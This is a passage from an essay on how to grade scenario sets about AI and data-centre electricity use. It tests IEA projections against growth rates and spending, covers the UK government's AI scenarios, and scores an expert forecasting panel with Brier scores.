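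Suppose a server draws at most 1,000 watts and 300 when idle, and the IEA assumes that *u* is 0.5. The average is then 650 watts. If *u* is really 0.7, the average is 790 watts. The projection and the later estimate would match, but both would be about 18% too low.

There is little independent data to check this against. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together used about 110 TWh in 2024, roughly a quarter of the world total. The IEA took most of this from company reports but inferred Amazon's consumption from data on water use. None of the four had reported figures for 2025 when the IEA made its estimate.

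#### What the new cases rule out

The 2026 report gives an evaluator a better test for 2030. This table shows the steady growth rate needed to reach each 2030 figure from 485 TWh in 2025.

| Case | 2030 (TWh) | Growth a year from 2025 | 2035, 2025 edition (TWh) | 2035, 2026 edition (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headwinds | 833 | 11.4% | About 700 | 942 |
| High Efficiency | 868 | 12.3% | About 970 | 1,013 |
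| Base | 945 | 14.3% | About 1,200 | 1,193 |
| Lift-Off | 1,008 | 15.8% | Over 1,700 | 1,637 |

Consumption grows more slowly in every case than it did in 2025. If it kept growing at the 2025 rate (16.6% before rounding), it would reach about 1,045 TWh in 2030, above the IEA's highest case, Lift-Off. The IEA attributes the slower growth to shortages of transformers, gas turbines, grid connections and the memory chips that AI needs. It thinks the memory shortage could last until at least late 2027.

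An AI bust would fall below the IEA's range. In its Headwinds scenario, AI disappoints investors, but data centres still use 833 TWh in 2030. If consumption levelled off at 650 TWh after a crash, the IEA would have missed by 183 TWh. The British office does include a crash in Slow Burn, where the AI market falls in 2028.

Electricity figures will be slow to show whether the IEA is right about the shortages. If consumption keeps growing at the 2025 rate, it would reach 659 TWh in 2027, compared with 633 TWh on a steady path to the Base Case. That 4% gap could easily be smaller than the error in the estimates.

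Spending may be a quicker check. The IEA's projections imply investment of $3.9 trillion in data centres from 2026 to 2030, an average of $780 billion a year. Leading technology companies had already planned to spend $715 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres, so the projections leave little room for growth. Fortune and SiliconANGLE reported in July 2026 that Amazon and Alphabet had raised their plans again. If the companies' total rose by 75% in 2027, the same increase they had planned for 2026, they would spend about half of the projected five-year total in two years. The comparison is rough because their budgets cover other things and other investors also build data centres.

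The AI part of the projection is bolder. Electricity use by data centres that specialise in AI grew by 50% in 2025, but in the Base Case it grows by only about 25% a year on average, a little more than tripling by 2030. Analysts cited by the IEA think memory production can support at most about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year until 2027. If manufacturers ship clearly more than that, the IEA will have overestimated how much the memory shortage limits growth.

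#### Changes between editions

The IEA wrote that its Headwinds scenario was "largely unchanged" from the year before, but the scenario's consumption figure for 2035 rose by about a third, from around 700 to 942 TWh. The Lift-Off figure fell slightly. This made the range for 2035 about 30% narrower, although the agency says uncertainty widens after 2030. It also says there could be "an even higher upside case after 2030", so it thinks consumption might exceed its range.

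An outcome of 800 TWh in 2035 would fall within the 2025 edition's range but below the 2026 edition's. An evaluator should therefore grade both editions. If she graded only the latest, the IEA could improve its record by revising its cases as 2035 approached.

The totals also may not show why an outcome occurred. In 2030, the totals for High Efficiency and Headwinds differ by only 35 TWh, although demand for AI is strong in the first and weak in the second. But the IEA breaks the totals down by type of data centre. Those that companies run for their own use consume 107 TWh in High Efficiency and 255 TWh in Headwinds. If the total turned out to be 850 TWh, an evaluator could use this breakdown to judge which explanation fits better.

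In High Efficiency, the IEA also assumes that demand for AI services stays the same as in the Base Case. Its own analysis suggests that this assumption will probably not hold, because the IEA explains elsewhere in the 2026 report that greater efficiency makes AI cheaper and increases its use.

### Who treats these sets as forecasts?

Some readers have treated the IEA's cases as forecasts. In April 2025, The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* reported that, according to the agency, data centre electricity demand "will reach about 945 terawatt hours" by 2030. PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to 'more than double' by 2030* called the figures predictions. The newsletter article *The IEA Weighs in* refers to the IEA's "forecasts", although its writer had advised on the 2025 report and reviewed it while working at the US State Department.

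An evaluator can reasonably grade the IEA's Base Case for 2030 as a forecast, because the IEA encouraged that reading. It wrote in its press release *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* that consumption "is set to double by 2030", without mentioning a case or a condition. In a note to the 2026 report's table of cases, the IEA tells readers to treat the 2035 figures as exploratory scenarios because of the high uncertainty. The note does not cover the 2030 figures, which suggests that the IEA is more confident about them.

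Quebec's energy regulator also has a copy of the 2026 report on its website, apparently because a company or another party filed it. Whoever filed it evidently thought it relevant to the regulator's work, but the filing alone does not show that they treated the cases as forecasts.

No government or company seems to have publicly cited the British, OECD or Shell AI scenarios as forecasts. The Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), written for officials, presented the British set as a way to explore plausible futures. The law firm Burges Salmon repeated the disclaimer on the earlier British set in *Policymaking for frontier AI in 2030*, and Londonderry Chamber, a business group in Northern Ireland, did much the same for the new set in *AI Scenarios 2030*.

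One reason may be that these sets are harder to misquote. A journalist can put 945 TWh in a headline and leave out the conditions, but Slow Burn has no comparable number. The British office invites some confusion, though, by asking departments to use its set as a "shared baseline", since many readers of energy scenarios take a baseline to be the expected future.

### A panel that gives probabilities

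The Forecasting Research Institute, an American group, instead uses scenarios to collect forecasts. In 2025 it gave a panel of experts slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that does not transform society. In the rapid one, it outperforms any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The institute asked panel members to predict what share of them would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best description of what had happened. On average they answered 23% for rapid and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for moderate.

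These categories are about as broad as the OECD's, and they cover nearly every speed of progress. But the percentages allow an evaluator to grade the answers. One way is the Brier score, which squares the gap between each probability and the result (1 for the scenario that happens and 0 for the others) and adds up the squares. Lower scores are better. If the shares are treated as probabilities, the panel can be compared with somebody who knew nothing and gave each scenario one-third:

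| What happens | Panel's score | Score for equal thirds |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Moderate progress | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Rapid progress | 0.91 | 0.67 |

The panel will do better than a forecast of equal thirds only if progress is moderate. One result would not prove much about the experts, but the institute asks them many other questions, some with earlier deadlines.

The method has two weaknesses. An expert who is certain that a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid" gives the same answer as one who thinks there is a 25% chance that everyone will, although they expect different futures. The panel also grades itself, so members who expected moderate progress may be more inclined to see it in 2030. Independent judges could reduce that bias.

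### What developers could publish in advance

A developer could first publish a rule for deciding which scenario came closest. The British office's existing scores would make this fairly easy. It could appoint judges to score the real world on the same six scales in December 2030. Slow Burn's scores, in the order given earlier, are 1, 3, 4, 1, 1 and 3. Suppose the judges give the real world 4, 3, 4, 1, 1 and 3. Five of the six scores match, but AI is far more capable than in Slow Burn, which is a scenario about slow progress. The rule would therefore have to set how much each scale counts.

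Developers should also list what they assume and what they project from those assumptions, as epidemic modellers advise. The British office assumes that the British government takes no action, which matters much more for some results than for others. If ministers pay employers to keep their staff and fewer people lose their jobs than projected, the office can fairly say that its assumption did not hold. It would have much less excuse for a mistake about the abilities of AI models, since British policy has little influence on American and Chinese companies.

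Figures for the years before 2030 would let an evaluator start testing the scenarios earlier. If consumption followed steady paths from the IEA's 2025 estimate, the highest and lowest cases would be only 4% apart in 2026 and about 12% apart in 2028. The agency could publish its own yearly figures for each case and say how large an error it expects in its estimates of past consumption. Readers would then know when they could use the data to distinguish the cases.

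Scenario developers could use their explanations to identify warning signs that would prompt a revision. The IEA might say, for example, that shipments of more than 25 gigawatts of AI servers in 2027 would lead it to revise its scenarios upward. It should also explain each later revision and keep the old figures easy to find. Where possible, the data on outcomes should come from another source. The IEA has asked technology companies to report their energy use more systematically, which would make it less dependent on its own model when checking its projections.

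The futures that scenario developers reject are also worth publishing, along with the reasons for rejecting them. If the British office listed the combinations it considered incoherent, an evaluator could check whether any of them occurred, without deciding whether a mixture of its five scenarios counts as a hit.

The office has a reason not to rank its scenarios by likelihood, since busy officials might ignore Take-Off if the office called it unlikely. But it could use the rule above to estimate the chance that the real world will fall outside all five scenarios, without saying which of the five is most likely. The IEA could do the same for its range of 833 to 1,008 TWh in 2030. Either organization could also give its probabilities for each scenario to an independent body, which would publish them after the scenarios' end date.

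Developers of a scenario set meant to improve policy should also record the decisions made using it. The British office says that departments have used its earlier scenarios widely to test their policies. If the office briefly recorded what each department planned before the test, what it changed afterwards and why, an evaluator could judge that claim even if AI in 2030 resembles none of the five scenarios.
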